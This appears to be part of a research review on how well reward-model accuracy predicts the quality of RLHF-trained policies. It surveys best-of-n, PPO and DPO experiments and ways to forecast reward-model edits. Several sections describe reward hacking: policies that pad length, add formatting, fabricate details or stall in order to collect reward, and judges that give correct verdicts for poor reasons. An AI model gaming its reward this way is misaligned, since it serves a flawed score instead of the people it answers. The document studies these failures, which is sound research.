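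Wen and colleagues work out the link between $d$ and accuracy numerically, but it has a closed form. The true and learned gaps between two random answers have a correlation of $\sqrt d$, and two normal variables with that correlation have the same sign with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\sqrt d)/180°$. In best-of-n, the retained gain is also $\sqrt d$, whatever the value of $n$. Therefore

$$\text{retained gain} = \sin\big(180° \times (\text{accuracy} - \tfrac12)\big).$$

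| Accuracy | Retained gain in best-of-n |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

If all errors were like this, accuracy would be all a developer needed to know for best-of-n, and the true reward would never fall as $n$ grew. Departures from the formula come from errors with more structure, such as the overrated answers of the top-error model. The experiment had both kinds of error. The true reward hardly fell at large $n$ when the truth model was the one trained on unflipped labels, but when it was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped, the true reward declined under nearly every learned model, including some with accuracies similar to those in the first case.

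How well accuracy predicted the outcome also depended on the choice of test pairs. It predicted best-of-n results best on pairs of a middling and a poor answer, and PPO results best on pairs of a very good and a middling answer. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so more of its answers rank near the top and mistakes there matter more.

Replacing the original RewardBench answers with answers from Llama-3-8B, the policy's starting model, lowered the Spearman correlation for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64 but raised it for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error had almost no relation to retained gain, which makes sense because without a KL penalty neither best-of-n nor PPO depends on the scale of the scores.

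These ten reward models differed only in how many labels were flipped, so their errors probably resemble random noise more than the errors of reward models from different developers do. When the researchers varied the amount of training data instead, accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well, possibly because the reward models were too similar for accuracy to separate them.

### The accuracy paradox

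Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) go further and argue in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that too much accuracy is harmful. They trained T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. Their reward models were based on Longformer, a small network for reading long texts, and scored an answer's relevance, factuality or completeness. They differed mainly in how long they had trained, from 2 steps to several thousand. After PPO, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy, for all three qualities and all three sizes of T5.

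Another set of reward models graded the policies, and those graders were hardly more accurate than the best reward models under test:

| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models tested | Accuracy of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

A grader's random mistakes average out over many answers, but its systematic ones do not, so a policy could rank first because its reward model shares the grader's biases.

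Looking for the best result across reward models and training steps, as Chen and colleagues did, also favours moderately accurate reward models, because for each quality there are many of them and only one most accurate model. If accuracy stopped mattering above some level and the remaining differences were due to chance, the best result would usually come from a moderately accurate reward model. That pattern alone therefore doesn't show that extra accuracy does harm.

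They suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting. Reward variance may also explain the paradox, since the most helpful reward models for relevance and completeness gave more variable scores than the most accurate ones. For factuality, however, the most helpful model's scores varied less. The paradox was observed in small models on one data set, and it needs to be tested with a much better grader before anyone should deliberately choose a less accurate reward model.

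### Policies rated by people

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had members of the public, rather than automatic graders, judge the trained models. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The reward model's top-ranked answer became the chosen answer, and the rejected answer came from a random place in the ranking, which was the same for every reward model. They then trained each copy on the resulting pairs with DPO.

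The nine policies and three unmodified Llama models were tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. They received 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The trained policies scored between 1172 and 1216, and the model they all started from scored 1178. On the arena's scale, a gap of 44 points means users would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

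Accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human votes had a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' arena standing, higher than that of accuracy on questions with checkable answers. A reward model can also rank 20 well-known chatbots by how often it prefers their answers, but how closely this ranking matched the public's had almost no relation to the quality of the trained policy. An average over thousands of answers can be right even when many of the individual comparisons are wrong, and DPO learns from the individual comparisons.

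Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the trained models, but Frick and colleagues had chosen the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores. Among models that all do well on a test, the remaining differences in score may reflect luck or tuning to the test more than quality.

The 0.77 is also likely to be too high. It is the best result from dozens of combinations of measure and subject area, all compared on the same nine policies, and the same combination would probably do worse on nine new ones. The researchers also suggest judging a reward model by its weakest subject areas, because a policy could exploit any weakness, but this raised the best correlation only to 0.80, which is too small a change to be evidence either way with nine policies.

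### One benchmark, two uses

In the largest comparison, Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n by using 113 reward models to choose among the same 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. They measured the quality of the chosen answers on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. The average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average on these tasks. Factuality was the most predictive part of the benchmark, and the mathematics part was especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding.

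The PPO experiments used 17 reward models, with the same language model as the starting policy. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version that its developers had trained by DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version, and the best of these policies was better.

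Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced poor policies, and these reward models all came from a different line of models than the policy. One such mismatch is using a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 Instruct to train a Tulu policy, even though both descend from the same base model. Policy quality also dropped, but by less, when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those in the PPO run. Lowering the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

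Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own line of models, instead of downloading the finished reward model. They report the same contrast between best-of-n and PPO for other benchmarks, so the problem isn't specific to the questions they chose.

Two features of the PPO experiment probably make the policies look more alike than they would in ordinary use. The researchers tried various settings and reported the best saved version of the policy for each reward model, so a policy that improved and then deteriorated would look like one that only improved. They also had to leave out reward models that split text into tokens differently from the policy, so even the mismatched pairs were fairly closely related.

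### Equal accuracy and a collapsed policy

An experiment in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows the failure that best checkpoints can hide. The paper studies generative reward models, language models that read two answers, write out their reasoning and then name the better one. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct for a poor reason, Qwen3-14B | Correct for a poor reason, RRM-32B |
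|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Frick and colleagues' human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B then each served as the reward model for training a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward kept rising in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tests.

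The last two columns give the researchers' explanation. They counted how many of the correct verdicts came with written reasons that missed the real difference between the answers. In their example, someone's presentation went badly, and a reward model rightly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because that reply uses bullet points. During training, a policy could earn the same reward by adding bullet points to an unsympathetic reply.

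Lai and colleagues therefore used a stricter score, the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and sound reasoning. Across their policies, this score correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy.

The contrast depends heavily on the collapse. They also list average results for six policies that did not collapse, and the correlations for those six are quite different:

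| Benchmark | Accuracy, all policies | Accuracy, six policies | Stricter score, all policies | Stricter score, six policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Frick and colleagues' human votes | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Without the collapsed policy, the stricter score still predicts better, but accuracy no longer looks useless. The collapsed policy belongs in the analysis because a collapse is what developers most want to foresee. However, the low correlations mostly reflect that one failure and are weak evidence of how well accuracy ranks the other reward models. The stricter score also partly measures agreement with Gemini-3-Pro, which both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other reasons matched them.

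### Small sets of reward models

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a similar problem in day-to-day development. Its developers trained reward models of four sizes on the same preference data and used each one to train the same policy, a model with 7 billion parameters. RewardBench scores rose with size:

| Parameters of the reward model | RewardBench score |
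|---|---|
| 7 billion | 92.0 |
| 14 billion | 93.2 |
| 32 billion | 93.6 |
| 72 billion | 95.2 |

The largest reward model produced the best policy on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, when scores were corrected for style. The policy trained with the smallest reward model learned to collect reward by writing longer answers, and it got worse at mathematics and coding. A reward model that scores 92 can evidently still lead to this kind of overoptimisation.

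In the developers' experience, reward models with low benchmark scores usually gave poor policies, but the top scorer didn't always give the best one. They suspect that differences between scores above 90 mean little on such an easy benchmark. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) likewise concludes, after repeated training runs, that a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily go with a better policy. These judgments deserve some weight because they come from people who train policies for a living. However, model size and accuracy rose together in the Nemotron experiment, so it can't separate their effects.

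*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each test pair contains two answers of good general quality, but only one meets that user's needs. The researchers used six reward models to guide Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, by best-of-16 and by PPO without a KL penalty. A larger language model graded the results against each user's stated needs.

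| Reward model | Average accuracy | Score with best-of-16 | Score with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |
| None (starting policy) | – | 0.1363 | 0.1363 |

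The Spearman correlation between accuracy on Ma and colleagues' benchmark and policy quality is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues present accuracy as a faithful predictor mainly because two rival benchmarks did worse. The correlations are low largely because the least accurate reward model, which barely beats guessing, ranked second in both uses. Without that model, they would be 0.70 and 0.90.

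They also give narrow confidence intervals, based on roughly a thousand answer pairs in each subject area, as evidence that the rankings are sound. Those intervals show that each reward model's accuracy was measured well, but six reward models is still a small sample.

### Why the results differ

**Number of reward models.** A correlation computed from only a few reward models is a very rough estimate. The intervals below use a standard approximation and treat the reward models as a random sample, which is an optimistic assumption.

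| Experiment | Use | Reward models | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Ma and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The two results with six reward models are compatible with almost any correlation, including the roughly 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-16. The 90 combinations in Wen and colleagues' experiment don't make up for the small number of reward models either, because they reuse the same ten. Researchers would need about 230 reward models per use to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.75 from one of 0.61 if they tested each use on separate reward models. They would need fewer if they tested both uses on the same reward models, but the largest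 of these PPO experiments had 17.

A small experiment can prove that accuracy can't guarantee a good outcome, with one repeatable case in which two reward models are equally accurate but one ruins the policy. Estimating how often this happens requires many reward models.

**Range of accuracy.** Correlations shrink when all the candidates are similar. Suppose accuracy and policy quality have a correlation of $r$ among all reward models, and a researcher tests only a group whose accuracies are spread out $u$ times as much. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation in that group is

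$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

With $r=0.87$, halving the spread of accuracy reduces the correlation to 0.66, and quartering the spread reduces it to 0.40. The scatter around the line doesn't change, so the prediction errors are no larger, but there is less variation in quality to predict.

The 113 reward models in the best-of-16 experiment covered a wide range of scores, but Frick and colleagues deliberately chose strong ones, and the HelpSteer3 accuracies in Lai and colleagues' experiment ran only from about 73% to 76%. Part of the disagreement would therefore remain even if everyone had used the same optimiser. A developer choosing among the top few reward models on a leaderboard is also comparing models with similar scores, so the lower correlations describe that choice better than 0.87 does.

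The answers in a benchmark may differ from those the reward model scores during training. Benchmarks collect answers from many language models, while the policy is a single model that changes as it trains. Best-of-n scores only the reference policy's answers, but PPO can produce answers unlike any in the benchmark or the preference data. The drop for reward models from another lineage suggests that this mismatch matters, as does the Nemotron developers' experience that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

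The DPO experiment used its reward models more as best-of-n does than as PPO does. They only ranked 16 answers from the starting policy and never scored anything the policy wrote later, which may be why accuracy predicted the outcome fairly well. Best-of-16 can move the policy by a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 nats, and best-of-1280 by at most about 6.2. PPO without a KL penalty has no such limit.

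In the personalisation test, all six reward models improved on the starting policy when used with best-of-16. With PPO, two of them more than doubled the starting policy's score and two others made it clearly worse. Outcomes that vary this much are harder to predict from any single number. Some of the variation comes from the training runs, so researchers who train only one policy per reward model can't tell a bad reward model from an unlucky run.

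### How far the claim holds

Accuracy can predict best-of-n performance well. The largest experiment, which is also the best evidence, found a high correlation. Its main limitation is that it used only 16 samples per prompt. With hundreds of samples, rare errors at the top of the ranking matter more, so Wen and colleagues' correlation of 0.75 at 1,280 samples may be a better guide.

For reinforcement learning, accuracy identifies bad reward models. Malik and colleagues and the Nemotron developers both found that reward models with low accuracy tend to produce poor policies, and Wen and colleagues found a positive correlation between accuracy and policy quality under every penalty they reported. But accuracy gives little help in picking the best of several reward models that are already decent. There is only weak evidence that a more accurate reward model is likely to make the policy worse.

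A low correlation can also come from two different situations. In one, every decent reward model leads to an equally good policy, as in most of the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues. Accuracy then predicts nothing because the policies barely differ in quality, and a developer who picks the second-best reward model loses almost nothing. In the other, a few reward models with good scores cause a collapse or a large drop in policy quality. Picking one of these is a serious mistake, and the one that accuracy does least to prevent, so a short trial run with the intended policy is more useful to a developer than another point of accuracy.

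## Which reward errors matter and how to measure them

Two equally accurate reward models can produce policies with opposite faults. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model from a small Qwen model and another from a small Llama model, using preference pairs from the same pool. They gave the Qwen model fewer pairs so that both reward models ordered 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. They then trained two policies against each reward model and asked them 300 factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist.

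| Starting policy | Reward model | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, so its policies made things up. The Llama reward model rewarded displays of diligence, and its policies learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving it.

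When a question suggested a wrong answer, both reward models also scored replies that agreed with it about as highly as replies that didn't, although two stronger reward models, used as the true reward, scored the agreeing replies much lower. But agreeing didn't increase the policies' reward, and training hardly changed how often they agreed. So the damage from an error depends on whether it makes training favour worse answers, which accuracy doesn't measure.

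### Where training moves probability

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors by how they affect the speed at which the true reward rises. The theory covers a single prompt with a finite list of answers. The policy is a linear softmax, in which each answer has a fixed list of features and a probability proportional to the exponential of their weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights by exact gradients in infinitely small steps, with no KL penalty.

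If no two answers share features, this is the simple policy from the discussion of reward variance, where each answer's number $\theta_y$ changes at the rate $\pi(y)\,(\hat r(y)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r])$.

In policy gradient training, an answer's logit falls when its score is below the policy's current average. Exact gradients never lower that average, so an answer that starts below it stays below it and generally gains no probability. It therefore makes little difference whether a bad answer scores slightly too low or far too low. Scoring the best answer too low does matter, because training should lead the policy to that answer.

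The factor $\pi(y)$ also makes errors on very unlikely answers harmless, at least for a while. In an earlier example, a reward model gave a score of 6 to a worthless answer with a one-in-a-million probability and 2 to everything else, and at a small $\beta$ the optimal policy gave the worthless answer 90% of the time. If we treat all the ordinary answers as one, training at the rate above takes about 125,000 units of time to raise the worthless answer's probability to one half, compared with 14 units if it starts at 1%. An error that is disastrous at the optimum may therefore never show up in a training run of ordinary length.

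This protection is weaker when answers share features. If long answers score well, training raises the probability of all long answers, including rare ones that the policy has never produced. Shang and colleagues prove a bound that allows for shared features, but it only covers answers whose starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time.

The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one. A less obvious error is giving a middling score to a bad answer that is likely under the starting policy. That answer never outscores the best one, but it can delay the policy's improvement for a long time.

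### When a wrong score helps

The same mechanism can make a reward error useful. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best answer is worth 1 and starts with a probability of 5%. A mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and starts at 50%, and three bad answers worth −1 each share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0, so under the true reward the best answer's logit initially grows at $0.05\times1 = 0.05$ and the mediocre answer's at $0.5\times0.8 = 0.4$. The policy settles on the mediocre answer, where the gradient almost vanishes.

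Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average score falls to −0.9. The best answer's number then grows at a rate of 0.095 while every other number falls, so the policy moves directly toward the best answer.

Choosing the reward with the higher initial score variance would have been a mistake here, since that variance is 0.82 under the true reward and only 0.19 under the faulty one. Under the true reward, the variance collapses later, once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time. A short trial would also be misleading, because training on the faulty score slightly lowers the expected true reward at first, as the policy moves away from an answer worth 0.8.

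The theorem behind this example shows that the extra training time caused by the mediocre answer grows without bound as the best answer's starting probability $p$ goes to zero. Training takes at least a constant times $p^{-14/13}$ with the true reward and at most a constant times $p^{-1}$ with the faulty reward. The ratio of these bounds grows only tenfold when $p$ falls by a factor of ten trillion, so the proof doesn't establish a large relative slowdown at realistic probabilities.

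The benefit of giving a mediocre answer a low score also depends on how similar it is to the best answer. If the two have opposing features, the mediocre answer delays training even more. If they are very similar, learning the mediocre answer helps the policy reach the best one, and a low score can hinder this. A decent draft often resembles an excellent one, so developers shouldn't mark down mediocre answers by default.

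Shang and colleagues found support for this mechanism when they trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier than the other, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one from the half-point reward. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. For some other pairs of constraints, the half-point reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

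### Harm-aware accuracy

Harm-aware accuracy counts a misordered pair as correct if the rejected answer scores below the average of the policy's own answers to that prompt, because training is unlikely to make such an answer more probable. For example, if a reward model gives the preferred answer a 1 and the rejected answer a 2, the pair counts as correct when the policy's answers average 3 and as wrong when they average 1.5. Shang and colleagues estimate the average from ten samples per prompt.

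The measure can be too lenient. In the first case, the preferred answer also scores below average, so training will steer the policy away from it. This is harmless or even helpful if the answer is mediocre, but harmful if it is excellent, and we can't tell which from a preference label.

They tested the measure with 13 reward models and four starting policies, training each combination three times, with ArmoRM as the true reward. The correlations in this table are Spearman correlations between accuracy and the increase in true reward. The last two columns show how much of the best available increase a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model. All the values follow from the paper's listed results.

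| Starting policy | Correlation, plain | Correlation, harm-aware | Increase lost, plain | Increase lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.11 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly does better for the two Llama policies, but it selected the same reward model for both, so the two zeros are not independent successes. For Qwen, the two measures hardly differ, probably because this policy had no instruction training and its answers score so low on average that few rejected answers score lower. With 13 reward models, a true correlation of zero could easily produce most of these values. Weighting pairs of likely answers more heavily did not consistently improve the results, which suggests that errors on unlikely answers aren't the main reason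 accuracy predicts so poorly here.

Neither measure predicted the worst failure. The reward model InternLM2 1.8B ranked in the middle on both measures for the smaller Llama policy, but after training against it, that policy beat its starting version on only 0.9% of prompts, according to a GPT judge. The same reward model produced the best of the 13 OLMo policies.

These results also weaken the case for using a benchmark to rule out bad reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest listed RewardBench 2 score in the group, 30.6, but produced the second-largest increase in true reward for both the larger Llama policy and OLMo. Accuracy correlated negatively with the increase in true reward when it was measured on RewardBench 2 questions instead of the training prompts.

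### Forecasting the effect of a change

Developers often already have a reward model and want to know what a change, such as a length penalty or retraining on more data, would do. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts this from samples of the current policy.

Let $f(y)$ be any feature of an answer that one can measure, such as its length. Suppose a training step multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta r(y)}$, for a small step size $\eta$, and rescales the results to sum to one. Since $e^{\eta r}\approx 1+\eta r$, the new policy is

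$$\pi'(y)\approx\pi(y)\Big[1+\eta\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big)\Big].$$

The average of the feature therefore changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[f]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\approx\eta\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[fr]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big)=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(f,r).$$

Taking this step with the new reward model instead of the old one changes the result by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(f,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the new score minus the old one. Averaging over prompts gives the forecast

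$$\text{change in the average of } f \;\approx\; \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r)\big].$$

Early in training, $\kappa$ is about $\eta$ times the number of steps. It would be $1/\beta$ if training reached the optimal KL-penalised policy. The covariance is computed across answers to the same prompt, so prompt offsets don't affect it.

If the feature is the true reward and the whole learned score replaces $\Delta r$, the formula gives the initial growth in true reward. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so this growth depends on both how well the scores correlate with the true reward and how much they vary. This may be why Razin and colleagues got their best predictions by combining accuracy with reward variance.

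A change in the reward can increase a feature that it doesn't reward directly. Suppose a policy gives four answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words equally often, and only the two longest have headers. A new reward model adds 1 point for headers. The covariance between length and the change in score is 50, so with $\kappa=0.1$ the average answer grows by about 5 words.

The alternative forecast uses each feature's deletion effect, which is the average drop in the reward model's score when one deletes the feature and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. It multiplies the change in each deletion effect, from the old reward model to the new one, by the covariances between features. In the example, it also gives 5 words. But if the new reward model adds another point to the 400-word answer for reasons unrelated to its headers, deleting the headers does not remove that point. The deletion forecast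 therefore stays at 5 words, while the covariance forecast rises to about 9.

### The 54 runs

To test both forecasts, Wang, Zhang and colleagues retrained a reward model eight times with altered labels. Each version raised or lowered the reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, in different combinations. They also trained a placebo on the same pairs, with labels that reproduced the original model's preferences. They then took six policies already trained against the original reward model and trained each one for 200 more steps against each of the nine versions, for a total of 54 runs. They had fixed the forecasts beforehand, using 16 answers to each of 200 prompts.

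Under two of the eight altered versions, answers grew until 30% and 48% of them hit the length limit. The main analysis leaves those two out, under a rule set in advance. For the other six, both methods correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes that had the same forecast sign for every starting policy. They differed in how well they predicted the size of the changes:

| Feature | Change explained by covariance | Change explained by prices |
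|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

The covariance forecast did better overall, mainly because of length, while the price forecast did better on headers. Including the two runaway versions would have widened the overall gap to 83% against 15%.

The researchers fitted $\kappa$ for each feature after seeing the results, so the 82% is not purely a forecast. In a stricter test, they kept those values and applied them to three real upgrades, each of which replaced the original reward model with one trained on more pairs. The covariance forecast explained 66% of the change after 200 steps.

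The fitted values of $\kappa$ were between 41 and 49, far below the 200 that the optimal KL-penalised policy would imply at the $\beta$ of 0.005 used in these runs. The size of a change therefore depends on details of training that the objective doesn't contain. It also depends on the algorithm. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, divides rewards by their spread within each prompt, so a forecast for GRPO must do the same. With that adjustment, the forecast got all 22 stable directions right and explained 75% of the change.

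### How long the forecast lasts

A change in formatting may be good or bad. Wang, Zhang and colleagues forecast harm using the gap between the learned score and the true reward as the feature, with both on a standard scale. They call this gap "rent", a term they take from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*.

Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the six altered reward models by their effect on rent closely matched the measured ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the measured ranking had largely reversed and the correlation was −0.77. A developer who ran every version for 30 steps and kept the best would therefore also have chosen badly. A trial run has to be long enough for such reversals to appear.

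The reversal did not occur with the three real upgrades. The forecast correctly predicted that all three would reduce rent, and their order was the same early and late. The order is weak evidence, because three items fall into a given order by chance one time in six. But the forecast also got the sign right in every case when the researchers added three more starting policies.

The size of the effects may explain part of the difference. The forecast effects of the six altered versions on rent ranged from −0.009 to 0.009, while those of the real upgrades ranged from −0.065 to −0.033. Later developments can easily overturn a ranking based on differences close to zero.

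Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect another cause. The late rise in rent was largest where policies had moved furthest from their starting point, and they moved furthest when the new reward model lowered the price of headers, which they were already using heavily. None of the real upgrades lowered that price. A follow-up test with equal price rises and cuts confirmed that cuts move the policy further, but the true reward did not fall correspondingly as the distance grew.

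In that test, they also recalculated the covariance after 400 steps. After a price cut, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled at one penalty weight and changed sign at another. A forecast made from the starting policy can therefore become inaccurate during training, so the researchers recommend repeating it at checkpoints.

Rent can fall without the answers improving, because it also falls when the learned score falls. For 13 earlier modifications, such as length penalties and random checks by a stronger judge, the forecast ranked the effects on rent after 100 steps with a correlation of 0.97, but the effects on true reward with a correlation of only 0.40. The researchers already knew these outcomes when they designed the forecast.

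### Checking a judge's reasons

Developers can also test the written reasoning of generative reward models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, collected people's reasons for preferring one answer and split them into separate points. Each model under test lists five reasons, and another language model matches them one to one with the human points. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the tested model recovers.

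One prompt asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the right response. Among other things, o3 identified that the rejected response exceeded the limit and never named the product, and it recovered three of the four human points. In contrast, o3-mini recovered none. It credited the right response for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but did not check their length.

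Across the benchmark, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was nearly 50% lower. The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human points. Some points may be missing because of the five-reason limit or legitimate differences in emphasis, so a low score doesn't prove that a verdict rests on a bad reason.

Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment, such training lowered rationale consistency from 25% to 21%, while rewarding both the verdict and the reasons raised it to 37%. With verdict-only training, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Lai and colleagues, who used a stricter score that also counts sound reasons, found a similar effect. After verdict-only training of Qwen3-14B, the share of its correct verdicts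 with poor reasons rose on all three of their benchmarks, for example from 40% to 47% on HelpSteer3. Their own method, which also rewards sound reasons, lowered it to 29%.

Policies trained with judges that gave better reasons also performed better. On a creative writing test, a policy trained with Wang, Liu and colleagues' combined method scored 69%, compared with 62% for one trained with a verdict-only judge. But the combined method also made the judge more accurate, averaging 84.6% on two benchmarks instead of 80.3%, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from better reasons rather than more accurate verdicts.

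Both groups depend on a reference for what counts as a good reason. The human points are expensive to collect. Lai and colleagues' test relies on Gemini-3-Pro, which had the lowest rates of poor reasons of any model, at 2% to 6% of its correct verdicts. Some of that lead probably comes from the model agreeing with itself. A model may also decide first and then write a plausible justification, so good reasons don't guarantee that the verdict depended on them.

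### What each measure requires

| Measure | Samples from the current policy | Outside judgments | Knowledge of the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | No | Preference labels | None |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Yes, to estimate average scores | Preference labels | Assumes policy-gradient training |
| Covariance forecast for a feature | Yes, scored by both reward models | None | Needed for the size of the change, and for how to scale the scores |
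| Covariance forecast for rent or true reward | Yes, scored by both reward models | Scores from a stronger judge | As above, and the forecast can expire |
| Check of reasons | No | Human reasons or a stronger model | None |

A developer without a stronger judge can still forecast whether a new reward model will make answers longer or add more lists, and then read some samples to decide whether that would be an improvement. This works only for features that someone thought to measure. With a stronger judge, the developer doesn't have to name the fault in advance, because the covariance between the reward and the judge's scores reflects any way the policy might gain reward without improving, as long as it appears in the samples and the judge can recognize it.

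Checks of a reward model's reasons don't depend on the policy, so a developer can run them once and reuse the results. However, the standard reward model gives no reasons to check. For such a model, measures based on policy samples are more practical, but they require new samples for every policy, and again as training changes the policy.
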